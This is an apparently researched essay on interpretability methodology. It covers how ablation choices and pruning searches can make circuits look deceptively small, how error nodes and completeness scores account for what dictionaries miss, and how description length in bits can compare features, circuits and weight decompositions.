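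A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into small pieces, suggested an explanation in a comment on the post. In a large network, many units push the output in opposite directions and their effects cancel. A search that can ablate any set of units can remove one side of a cancelling pair and keep the other.

Suppose that, on female names, one node raises the logit of "when" by 4 and another lowers it by 4. The full model never outputs "when" after "rita went to the woods", because the two effects cancel. If the search keeps the first node and ablates the second, the logit rises by 4 and the circuit solves the nonsense task. Both nodes are part of the model, but the circuit's behaviour comes from ablating the second one.

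A model with 10,000 nodes has about $10^{87}$ possible sets of 30 nodes, so specifying one set takes about 290 bits. The prompts used only ten names, so 10 bits are enough to record which of the two tokens should follow each name. The mask can therefore carry far more information than the task requires, though this doesn't prove that a suitable set of nodes exists for any given task. Choosing a mask by gradient descent is, in effect, a second round of training. Earlier work on image recognition found masks that perform well even on networks with random weights, which have no learned behaviour to find.

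Pruning can also exploit layer normalisation, in which a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size before the final step. If ten nodes each write 0.3 in the direction of the right answer and the whole vector has size 10, the signal after division is 3 / 10 = 0.3. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and ablates nearly everything else, so that the vector's size falls to 1, the signal is still 0.3 / 1 = 0.3.

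To prevent this, jacob_drori recorded the scaling factors from a run of the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the single node would then contribute 0.3 / 10 = 0.03, and the circuit would need the other nine to match the full model. Freezing the factors made circuits much larger at the same loss, but it did not reliably make them more like the model. In the larger of two sparse models, circuits found with frozen factors did better on same-gender sentences, and in the smaller model they did worse. Both results may partly reflect chance in the choice of search settings, because all 100 runs for each model and task shared the settings from one round of tuning.

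Gao and colleagues' search includes a second rescaling, which frozen factors would not prevent. After pruning, it fits a scale and a shift to the final logits, because the pruned circuits tend to be badly calibrated. If a circuit favours the right token by a logit gap of only 0.2 on every prompt, its loss is about 0.60. Multiplying the logits by 10 lowers the loss to 0.13, under the 0.15 target, without adding a node. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this step is principled in general. It seems defensible for testing whether the circuit contains the information needed for the answer, but less so for measuring how much of the model's confidence the circuit explains.

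### What should replace an ablated unit?

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues that when people call a unit unimportant, they usually mean that its value on a particular input carries no information relevant to the task. They do not mean that removing the unit would leave the model unaffected, since later layers may rely on its usual range of values. The matching experiment is to replace the unit's activation with its activation on a different, randomly chosen input. Zero and mean ablation test slightly different claims from each other, and neither tests this one. They set the unit to values that may never occur in normal use, and they remove the variation that the model normally has to handle.

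| Value in place of the unit's activation | What the circuit can leave out |
|---|---|
| Zero | Units whose complete removal does no harm to the task |
| Mean over general text | Units that are useful only for their average value |
| Mean over the task's sentences | Anything that the task's sentences share |
| Value from the twin sentence | Anything that the two twins share |
| Value from a random input | Units whose information the circuit can do without, even when they add noise |
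| Constant that minimises the loss | Units that a well-chosen constant can stand in for |

Gao and colleagues avoid using the twin sentence partly because, in their task about sets and strings, both twins use the same variable name, so this method misses the part of the circuit that carries the name to the end of the text. In their early experiments, it gave good scores but circuits they found unsatisfying.

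The last row of the table comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), in which Li and Janson propose replacing a unit's value with the constant that gives the best performance. This measures how well the model could do without the unit's information. With this replacement they found circuits that were both smaller and lower in loss than with earlier ablations. The method is meant to avoid penalising a circuit for damage that the ablation itself causes, for example by making the model mistake one input for another. It doesn't protect against the opposite error, in which the ablation helps the circuit.

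A post titled *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three published circuits and identifies six ways experiments on circuits vary. It concludes that the choice of ablation determines the task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that this choice can even reverse the ranking of search methods, which is why the software reports several checks instead of one score.

### Tests that a lucky circuit should fail

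The comment that explained cancellation also proposed a remedy, which is to stop ablating everything outside the circuit at once. As in Edge Pruning, each unit $i$ outside the circuit can have a mask $m_i$, from 0 for fully ablated to 1 for untouched. The usual test sets every $m_i$ to 0. If the outside units really don't matter, the loss $L$ should stay low for every other setting as well. No one can try them all, so there are two ways to sample them:

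$$\text{random: } \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}}\,[L(\mathbf{m})] \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } \max_{\mathbf{m}}\,L(\mathbf{m})$$

In the random version, each mask is drawn independently, as in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). In the adversarial version, gradient ascent finds masks that hurt the circuit's performance as much as possible. The nonsense circuit would do badly on both. A random mask restores half of the ablated node's effect on average, and an adversarial mask restores all of it, so the two effects cancel again and "when" loses its advantage.

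Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use both kinds of mask on pieces of a model's weights. They require every subset of pieces that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. If two pieces cancel, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, this criterion counts both as important, whereas the usual test could leave both out. Circuits that meet the stricter criterion will therefore tend to be larger, and their size depends less on lucky choices of what to remove.

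Researchers also have to choose how strong the adversary is. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the outputs of their decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They call the decomposition somewhat robust at 20 steps and not at all robust at 160, and add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. An adversary that can tune its masks to each input can break a sound circuit by adding up small, irrelevant effects. The comment on the replication therefore recommends making the adversary use the same masks for a whole batch of inputs.

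Causal scrubbing asks for more, because it also tests what each node in the circuit is supposed to mean. A hypothesis consists of the model's computation drawn as a graph, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping between them. For the string-closing circuit, the hypothesis would be that one neuron stands for "there is an opening quote here" and the other for "it is double" or "it is single". It permits two kinds of replacement:

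- A node inside the circuit can take its activation from any other input on which its supposed meaning is the same. The second neuron's activation on one double-quoted string should be as good as its activation on any other.
- A unit outside the circuit can take its activation from any input at all.

The procedure makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, working back from the output to the input, and compares the resulting loss with the original. If the loss rises, some part of the hypothesis is wrong.

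Resampling should expose the wrong indirect-object rule better than zeros or means. Suppose a circuit keeps only the part of the model that uses the second name. With zeros or means, the part that uses the first name contributes the same constant to every sentence, so its output cannot conflict with the circuit's. With activations from a random sentence, it would push the prediction towards "him" or "her" based on the name in that other sentence, and would be wrong about half the time. Since the full model relies mostly on that part, the loss should rise sharply. An adversary that can only switch units back on might miss the problem on opposite-gender sentences, where the two rules agree. Testing the circuit on sentences where the two rules differ is still the check that takes the least compute.

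Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. The first kind of replacement worked on some tasks but not on others, and even the second kind alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They still defend mean ablation, partly because they expect unusual activations to harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for ablations chosen at random, but a search that tries many masks and keeps the best will select the rare ones that help. The nonsense task shows that such a search can find them, at least with zero ablation in a small model. The defence is better supported where they checked a circuit's predictions against the full model, as with the nested lists. They still describe their validation as having "considerable rigor" in the abstract for the version at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

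Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses, so a wrong hypothesis can pass if the replacements it allows make the model better on some inputs and worse on others. If the loss is 0.3 on each of two sentences and becomes 0.1 and 0.5 after the replacements, the average is still 0.3. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggests comparing losses input by input, which would show a change of 0.2 on each sentence. It also warns that a hypothesis can pass because it is too vague to rule anything out. For example, the claim that the whole model matters permits no replacements, so it passes trivially.

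Some units are hard to classify under any of these tests. jacob_drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated alone, then checked how many of the top 20 each circuit included, and all the circuits scored badly. But the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, so they may only keep other activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. Whether to count such nodes depends on whether the count should measure what the model needs to run at all or only what it computes for the task.

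### How much of the size gap remains?

The replication supports the claim that training with sparse weights gives smaller circuits, clearly on two tasks and weakly on the third. However, the models it compared did not all have the same number of non-zero weights, and it did not reproduce the 16-fold figure. jacob_drori attributes the problems to the pruning algorithm and takes no position on whether weight-sparse training is promising.

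Part of that figure may come from counting edges, because ten nodes that write to ten others have 100 edges between them in a dense model and may have only a few in a very sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows how misleading this can be in image models pruned after training. Circuits in the pruned models had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and 9 times fewer at 90%, but deleting that share of all weights would alone make a circuit about 3 or 10 times smaller. The circuits did not take up a smaller share of the surviving weights, and at matched performance they were slightly larger than the dense model's. Gao and colleagues train their models to be sparse from the start and make them much sparser, so their result may be different in kind. The replication also found a gap in node counts, which this effect cannot explain.

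Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions, with no stray connections between unrelated features. This is a structural reason to expect sparse and dense models to differ. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* offers evidence that does not rely on pruning for a task. It describes an automated procedure that writes a short account of when a single weight matters, then checks that account on new text from the full training distribution. The procedure succeeded for 17–35% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 5–9% in two dense ones.

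We don't yet know how large the size gap between dense and sparse circuits would be under a stricter search, and jacob_drori lists that comparison as a next step. A dense model has more small, cancelling effects for a search to exploit, so its circuits may now be too small by a larger factor, in which case the gap would widen. The gap would narrow if what the search removes accounts for more of the small size of sparse circuits.

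## How should the unexplained part be counted?

Ablating everything outside a circuit can make the circuit look small by removing parts that the model relies on. An unpruned attribution graph removes nothing. Its error nodes add back whatever the features miss, so the graph always gives the model's exact output, but its feature count can still mislead. With an empty dictionary, the error nodes would contain the full output of every MLP, and the graph would reproduce the model's output with no features. Any behaviour can therefore get a count of zero, and other counts are hard to interpret unless we know how much the error nodes contribute to the output.

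### What an error node contains

Each error node covers one MLP at one token. Ameisen and colleagues draw edges from it to later features and to the output, but none into it. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for plural subjects. In "The keys on the cabinet", an MLP still writes "plural" at "keys", and an error node passes the signal to the features that promote "are". The graph shows no source for this signal, although in the model it depends on the word "keys" and on everything that earlier layers computed from it.

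Counting each error node as one more node doesn't measure how much the dictionary leaves unexplained, because the number of error nodes depends only on the model and the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a ten-token prompt has 170 places for an error node whether the dictionary is empty or nearly perfect.

A single error node may also stand for far more features than the dictionary uses to reconstruct the rest of the vector. Halving the error of a dictionary with a million features and 32 active would take about 2,300 active features, some 70 times as many, according to the formula that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's activations. The formula may not hold for that many active features, and it describes SAEs, not transcoders.

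Error nodes can make up most of a graph when the prompt is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace the refusal features back to their source. A feature count for this refusal would cover little more than its last steps. The team suspects that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike typical prompts. If so, low feature counts may be least reliable for rare behaviours.

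### Two scores for how much the features explain

Both scores come from the matrix $B$, which gives the total influence of one node on another over all paths. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that we can trace back to the input tokens through features alone:

$$R = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}$$

Here $t$ is the output node and $e$ runs over the input tokens. The rest of the influence starts at error nodes. For the graph completeness score, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give a definition that we can write as

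$$C = \frac{\sum_n w_n\,(1-\varepsilon_n)}{\sum_n w_n}$$

where $n$ runs over the nodes that have incoming edges, $\varepsilon_n$ is the share of node $n$'s input that comes from error nodes, and $w_n$ is the node's influence on the output. The output node itself has a weight of 1.

An invented graph shows how the replacement score and completeness differ. The output "are" gets 80% of its input from a feature at "cabinet" that promotes plural verbs, and 20% from an error node. That feature gets 75% of its input from a plural-noun feature at "keys", and 25% from another error node. The plural-noun feature gets all its input from the word "keys". The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The three nodes have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, so completeness is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 2.4 = 0.83. It is higher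 because it counts each partly explained step, while the replacement score counts only influence that we can trace all the way back to the input.

Two of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show the same gap. Both explain why their 18-layer model continues "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and each uses a dictionary of 10 million features.

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
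|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length probably accounts for much of the difference in replacement scores. Each step back from the output is another chance to end up at an error node, and per-layer graphs have longer paths. For another prompt, an analogy between capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one. If the chance of avoiding an error node at each step equalled the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.60 and 0.40. The path lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the close match between these estimates and the actual replacement scores may be partly luck.

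Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps that the model takes, so a dictionary's replacement score could also rise because it describes the model less accurately. The score is therefore safer for comparing behaviours within one dictionary than for choosing between types of dictionary.

### Pruning adds to the unexplained part

Because pruned nodes count as errors, each threshold in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example has a cost in completeness:

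| Nodes kept | Completeness score | Gain per extra node |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The last nodes added each explain about a tenth as much as the first extra nodes. Raising completeness from 0.58 to 0.87 multiplies the node count by nearly nine, so a small difference in completeness between two behaviours can correspond to a large difference in node count, especially near the top of the range.

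Keeping more nodes recovers only what pruning removed. Even with every node kept, the score stays below 1 wherever the dictionary fails to reconstruct an MLP's output, and only a better dictionary can fix that. Reporting the unpruned score next to the pruned one therefore helps separate the two losses.

Some studies use a node count without reporting either score. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) build a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and prune it to about 80% of the influence. They include the number of remaining features in a group of statistics that they call "a coarse measure of the computation's complexity and uncertainty". They list tokens, features and outputs as nodes, but not errors. They analyse a version of Llama 3.1 8B in which transcoders replace the MLPs, so the transcoders' errors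 change the computation instead of appearing in the graph.

This may not matter for their purpose, which is to predict whether a reasoning step is correct, because a count can help with prediction whatever it measures. The count is weaker as a measure of complexity, because a difference between two steps could come from the transcoders describing one of them less well.

### How large is the residual?

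Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries have a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku therefore has both the higher L0 (235, against 88) and the larger unexplained part, so the two L0 values are not compared at equal error.

Errors of this size add up over layers. When the team replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with transcoder features and left out the error nodes, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text.

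For SAEs, researchers often replace the original activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They usually report the share of loss recovered, relative to ablating the activation entirely. This can make a large residual look small, mainly because ablation damages the model's predictions so much. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the reconstruction, and rises to 8.0 with the activation ablated. The SAE has recovered (8.0 − 2.3) / (8.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss, but the rise of 0.3 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right next token has fallen by about a quarter.

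Researchers call the part that dictionaries fail to capture "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what this error consists of. Using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the activation. On held-out activations, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Predicting only the size of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance.

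Random noise could not be predicted this way. Much of the error is therefore structured information that the model computed and the dictionary missed, so it is misleading to treat an error node as having no inputs. Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error from SAE reconstructions of the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream. These explained up to about 10% of it, so a graph could include some edges into its error nodes, but most of the error would still have no traceable source.

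When Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same L0, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank in the middle layers as the dictionary grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant. In other layers, the rest shrank slightly. They suspect that the constant part contains fewer undiscovered features, because a new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and learned features that were harder to interpret. The gap is modest, and they ran this test on the errors of a single SAE. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out the constant part also raises the loss.

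If that reading is right, we can't convert the whole residual into a number of undiscovered features, since some of it may not be a sparse sum of features. Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. Feature counts for behaviours that depend on those tokens will probably stay too low as dictionaries grow, while the counts for other behaviours become more accurate.

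### What neither score measures

An attribution graph takes attention patterns as given, so influence that passes through an attention head counts as explained if it traces back to a feature or a token, even though the graph doesn't show why the head attended there. A graph can therefore have a replacement score close to 1 and still leave out the main step of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote the same word, but it doesn't show how the model copies the word. In simpler models, researchers have found that this kind of copying happens through an attention head that finds "Sally" because the word follows an earlier "Aunt".

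In another example, the model has to choose whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", mainly shows a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The team found three features that seem to mark the correct answer only after further investigation, and its interventions showed that they play a crucial role. A feature count from the original graph would have measured how the model reports its choice but not how it makes that choice.

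Including attention would make graphs much larger. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token. With 88 features active at each token, there are 7,744 pairs per head. Subject-verb agreement depends heavily on finding the subject, so freezing attention probably hides more of its mechanism than it would for a behaviour that runs mostly through MLPs. Matching the two behaviours' replacement scores would not correct for this.

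The graphs also include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and that features for well-known people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are inactive, so the graph and the count leave them out, although suppressing them is part of why the model answers.

A high score also doesn't show that the features work the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small changes inside the model and its feature-based replacement and comparing the effects. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the match got worse with each further layer. Larger dictionaries had better graph scores but slightly worse agreement in this test, so a smaller residual doesn't guarantee a more accurate description.

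### Longer conversations get higher scores

Der and colleagues built graphs of whole conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. An ordinary SAE gives a separate set of features for every token, so graphs of long conversations become unmanageable. Their turn-averaged SAE reconstructs the average activation over a whole turn (one message from the user or the assistant). For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with 128 active features at each of four layers, this cuts the number of possible nodes from 128,000 to about 5,000.

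The smaller graphs explain less. In 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, the turn-averaged SAE had the lowest replacement and completeness scores of the three designs tested. Whether its residual counts as small depends on what it has to reconstruct. Its reconstruction error was 0.097 on turn averages but 1.8 on individual tokens, where an SAE that always output zero would score 1.

The best graph scores came from a nested SAE, in which half the dictionary also learns to reconstruct the turn average. Its reconstruction error on individual tokens was slightly higher than the ordinary SAE's, 0.167 against 0.162. Reconstruction error and graph scores can therefore rank dictionaries differently, so a study that matches the residual has to specify which measure it matched.

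For all three designs, both scores rose with the length of the conversation. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that input tokens may account for a smaller share of the influence, but they haven't tested either idea. Until someone does, equal scores on a short prompt and a long one are weak evidence that the features explain both equally well. Comparisons between behaviours should use prompts of similar length.

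### Comparing two behaviours

Suppose, as an invented example, that the graph for behaviour A has 25 features and a replacement score of 0.5, and the graph for behaviour B has 40 features and a score of 0.8. A's lower feature count doesn't show that it is simpler, because half of the influence on its output starts at error nodes or pruned nodes, compared with a fifth for B.

Dividing each feature count by the fraction explained does not reliably correct for the unexplained part. It gives 25 / 0.5 = 50 features for A and 40 / 0.8 = 50 for B, but it assumes that explaining everything takes proportionally more features. In the acronym graph, later features usually explain less than earlier ones, which would push A's total further above 50 than B's. Part of the residual may also not consist of features, as the dark-matter results suggest. A's missing half could be a few features that the dictionary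 lacked or most of the mechanism, and we can't determine which from the counts and scores.

What we can do is prune B until its score also falls to 0.5, and then compare. Suppose that doing this at several levels gives:

| Replacement score | Features for A | Features for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12 |
| 0.8 | Not reached | 40 |

B now needs fewer features than A at every score that both reach, which reverses the ranking by the original counts. If B had needed 30 features at 0.5, the original order would have held at that level. Either way, the comparison at 0.5 supports a claim about how many features it takes to trace half of the influence on each output, but not about which behaviour is simpler overall, because the other half of the influence on A's output is still unexplained.

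Feature counts should be compared only when both graphs leave the same amount unexplained on the same score, and when they use the same dictionary and similar prompts. Pruning the higher-scoring graph can always produce a match. Raising the lower score is more informative, but it is possible only if pruning lowered that score or a better dictionary is available. A new dictionary has to be used for both behaviours.

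Plotting the count against the residual is better still. As with faithfulness curves, the ranking is most reliable when one behaviour's curve is lower throughout. If the curves cross, one behaviour may have a few features that account for most of it and many that each add a little, and a single ranking would hide that.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, apply the same idea to a model's entire output by estimating the subgraph of each size that best approximates it. They find two phases in a variety of language models. A small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, reproduces the most likely next tokens, but matching the rest of the output distribution takes more nodes. A test based only on the top answer could therefore give a small count for a model that uses many more nodes to produce its full output.

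Curves still give two numbers for each behaviour, the feature count and the size of the residual, but no rule for trading a few more features against a slightly smaller residual. Adding up the bits needed to describe both would provide that rule.

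## Can a count be turned into bits?

We can measure features and the residual on one scale, in bits, by encoding both in a message that describes one activation vector from inside a model. The message names the active features, gives the strength of each and corrects the remaining error. The receiver also needs a copy of the dictionary to decode it. The total number of bits is the vector's description length under that code, while a feature count gives only the number of features listed.

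Identifying a unit takes more bits when there are more units to choose from. Naming one of the roughly 459,000 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B has at each token takes 18.8 bits. Naming one of the 10 million transcoder features in Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for their 18-layer model takes 23.3 bits. A circuit of 200 of these features has the same node count as a circuit of 200 of these neurons, but listing its nodes takes about 890 more bits.

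*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to separate three senses in which one explanation can be simpler than another. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity. Node counts and L0 measure parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that a count gives a very complex entity the same weight as a very simple one. Measuring length in bits helps with the second problem, because a complex entity takes longer to describe, but someone must first choose a code.

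### One token's features in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as such a code. If the dictionary has $D$ features, we can number them, and giving the number of one feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits. Recording its strength to a fixed precision takes another $B$ bits. For a token with $L_0$ active features, the description length is therefore at most about

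$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)\ \text{bits.}$$

An open SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, with 65 active on an average token. Identifying an active feature takes 14.6 bits, and Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for its activation strength, so each active feature takes 21.6 bits and all 65 take 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

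The formula is an upper bound because it encodes the features as an ordered list, and we don't need the order. The same 65 features can be listed in 65! ways, so recording the order wastes about 300 bits, and an encoding that leaves it out takes only about 1,100. Frequent features can also have shorter codes. A feature that is active on a quarter of all tokens needs only 2 bits, while one that is active on one token in a thousand needs about 10.

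The comparison with 5,376 bits favours the SAE, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this slightly unfair, but the effect is large. Suppose we also send the residual, the part the SAE misses, to the same absolute precision as the direct code. Its entries are about a quarter as large as the original ones, which saves 1.9 bits on each, or about 1,470 bits in total. Adding the 1,405 bits for the features gives a full message of about 5,300 bits, hardly shorter than the direct code. This assumes that the error is spread evenly over the entries, but it suggests that most of the SAE's advantage comes from leaving out 7% of the variance.

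By the same arithmetic, one more active feature adds 21.6 bits, so it is worth including if it shortens the code for the residual by at least that much. With 768 entries, that means removing about 3.8% of the remaining squared error. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler rule: they fix a tolerance for the error, train several SAEs that meet it, and choose the one with the shortest code. Unlike counting the residual's bits, this rule cannot compare SAEs with different errors.

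### Between the sparsest and the densest code

The paper's most extreme example is a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature is active at a time, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, identifying it takes 128 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 1,999 bits. Adding 7 bits for the feature's strength, the formula gives 2,006 bits. This is more than the SAE's 1,405, although an L0 of 1 is as sparse as a code can be. (The paper reports 13,993 bits because it multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding them.)

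But this code is exact, and it is much shorter than the two exact codes above because the text determines the activation vector, so anyone who has the table needs only the text. That table is the dictionary, and it would need about $10^{602}$ vectors. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their totals because one sends it only once, while the feature lists grow with the number of tokens. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 dictionary, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. Using it saves 3,971 bits per token over the direct code, which makes up for its size after about 34,000 tokens. No amount of data would make up for the size of the table of texts.

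A code can also be short without explaining anything. For example, the text plus a copy of GPT-2 completely describes every activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, which means that understanding each feature separately is enough to understand several together.

For dictionaries of ordinary size, the bound implies that doubling the dictionary adds 1 bit to every feature's name. In the GPT-2 example, doubling reduces the bits per token only if L0 falls from 65 to 62 or lower. By Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues' formula, a dictionary of a million features with 32 active matches one of 32,768 with 260 active. At 7 bits per strength, the larger dictionary needs 864 bits per token and the smaller one 5,720, not counting the bits needed to describe the dictionaries themselves.

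Ayonrinde and colleagues found the dictionary width that gives the shortest code in an experiment on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many widths to the same reconstruction error and rounded each activation strength to about 5 bits. Narrow dictionaries needed many active features, so the strengths took up most of the code, and the features looked like small fragments of digits. The widest dictionaries needed few active features, but identifying which ones were active took many bits, and the features looked like whole digits from the training set. The shortest code came from an intermediate width, where the features resembled pen strokes shared by several digits. Pen strokes are the most natural way to describe handwriting, but the team judged the features by eye, and digit images are much simpler than a language model's activations.

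We can also use description length to decide whether to split features. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of tokens, and a larger dictionary adds a third for the case where both are present. We can ignore activation strengths and count the ideal number of bits needed to specify which features are on.

| Both present on | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
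|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

L0 always favours the third feature. The bits favour it only when the two features occur together often, as a phrase does.

A behaviour's L0 can rise while its description in bits gets shorter. If 10% of tokens concern an animal and 4% a bird, a dictionary with separate features for birds and for other animals has an L0 of 0.10. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending "animal" first, and "bird" only if "animal" is on. L0 then rises to 0.14, but the bits per token fall slightly, from 0.570 to 0.566.

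### The bits needed to name a circuit

A circuit is a selection from a graph that we already have, so describing it means saying which edges to keep. If the model has $N$ edges and the circuit keeps $k$ of them, there are $\binom{N}{k}$ possible selections, and naming one takes

$$\log_2\binom{N}{k}\ \text{bits.}$$

GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. Specifying which of them are in Edge Pruning's 390-edge indirect-object circuit takes 3,042 bits, or 7.8 per edge. Specifying ACDC's 1,040-edge circuit takes 6,634 bits. The ACDC circuit has 2.7 times as many edges but takes only 2.2 times as many bits, because each edge takes fewer bits to specify when the circuit includes more of the graph.

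We can add the bits needed to correct the circuit's mistakes to the same total, and the best circuit size then depends on how much data the code has to cover. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit takes 42 bits to name and is 86.7% accurate, so recording which answers to correct takes 0.57 bits per sentence. Their average circuit from the DiscoGP search has 987 edges and takes 6,372 bits to name, but at 99.95% accuracy the corrections take only 0.006 bits per sentence. For 1,000 sentences, the totals are about 610 and 6,380 bits, so the three-edge circuit gives the shorter description. The larger circuit gives the shorter description after about 11,300 sentences. For fewer than about 100 sentences, listing the answers at one bit each is shorter than using either circuit.

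This sum has a counterpart in philosophy. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily adjust it to fit any observation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise this by scoring an explanation as the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. With everything in bits, the score is the total above with its sign reversed, and the small edits would be adding or removing an edge. In a circuit that passes this test, every edge saves at least as many bits in corrections as it takes to name.

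However, the code counts the bits needed to choose a part but not those needed to describe its contents. The three-edge circuit runs through GPT-2's first MLP, which has about 4.7 million weights, but the code counts only the bits needed to name that MLP. Masking individual weights avoids this but requires a much longer list. Cao and colleagues used an early version of the idea in 2021, in a method called subnetwork probing. To find out whether a language model represents a linguistic property such as part of speech, researchers usually train a small new network on its activations, but the new network may learn the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead learned a mask that removes weights from the model until what remains does the task, and compared the two approaches at equal levels of complexity.

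A subnetwork found this way, like the circuit for the nonsense task, may not be one the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is likely, because the methods that find subnetworks never test partial ablations.

### Shortest descriptions of the weights

Another approach is to learn the parts so that the description is short. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Only a few components should be needed on any input. A component can span several layers, so a stored fact such as "the sky is blue" might use neurons scattered over much of the network and still count as one component.

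Each component should also be simple, which they measure by rank. A matrix of rank 1 reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output, and the rank of any other matrix is the number of such pieces needed to build it. With $C$ components, where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in layer $l$, the ideal objective for an input is

$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Bigl(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\Bigr)$$

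This bound has the same form as the SAE bound. Identifying one of the $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits used to specify the strength of each rank-1 piece.

The objective determines when two pieces count as one component. With 1,024 components and an $\alpha$ of 8, a rank-1 piece takes 18 bits whenever it is active: 10 to identify it and 8 for its rank. Two such pieces merged into one component take 10 + 16 = 26 bits whenever either is active. Merging therefore gives the shorter code if both are active in more than 44% of the cases where at least one is. If $\alpha$ is 2, the threshold falls to 17%, so more pieces merge and the count falls. Braun and colleagues say that $\alpha$ effectively sets the resolution. At zero, everything merges into one component, the network itself.

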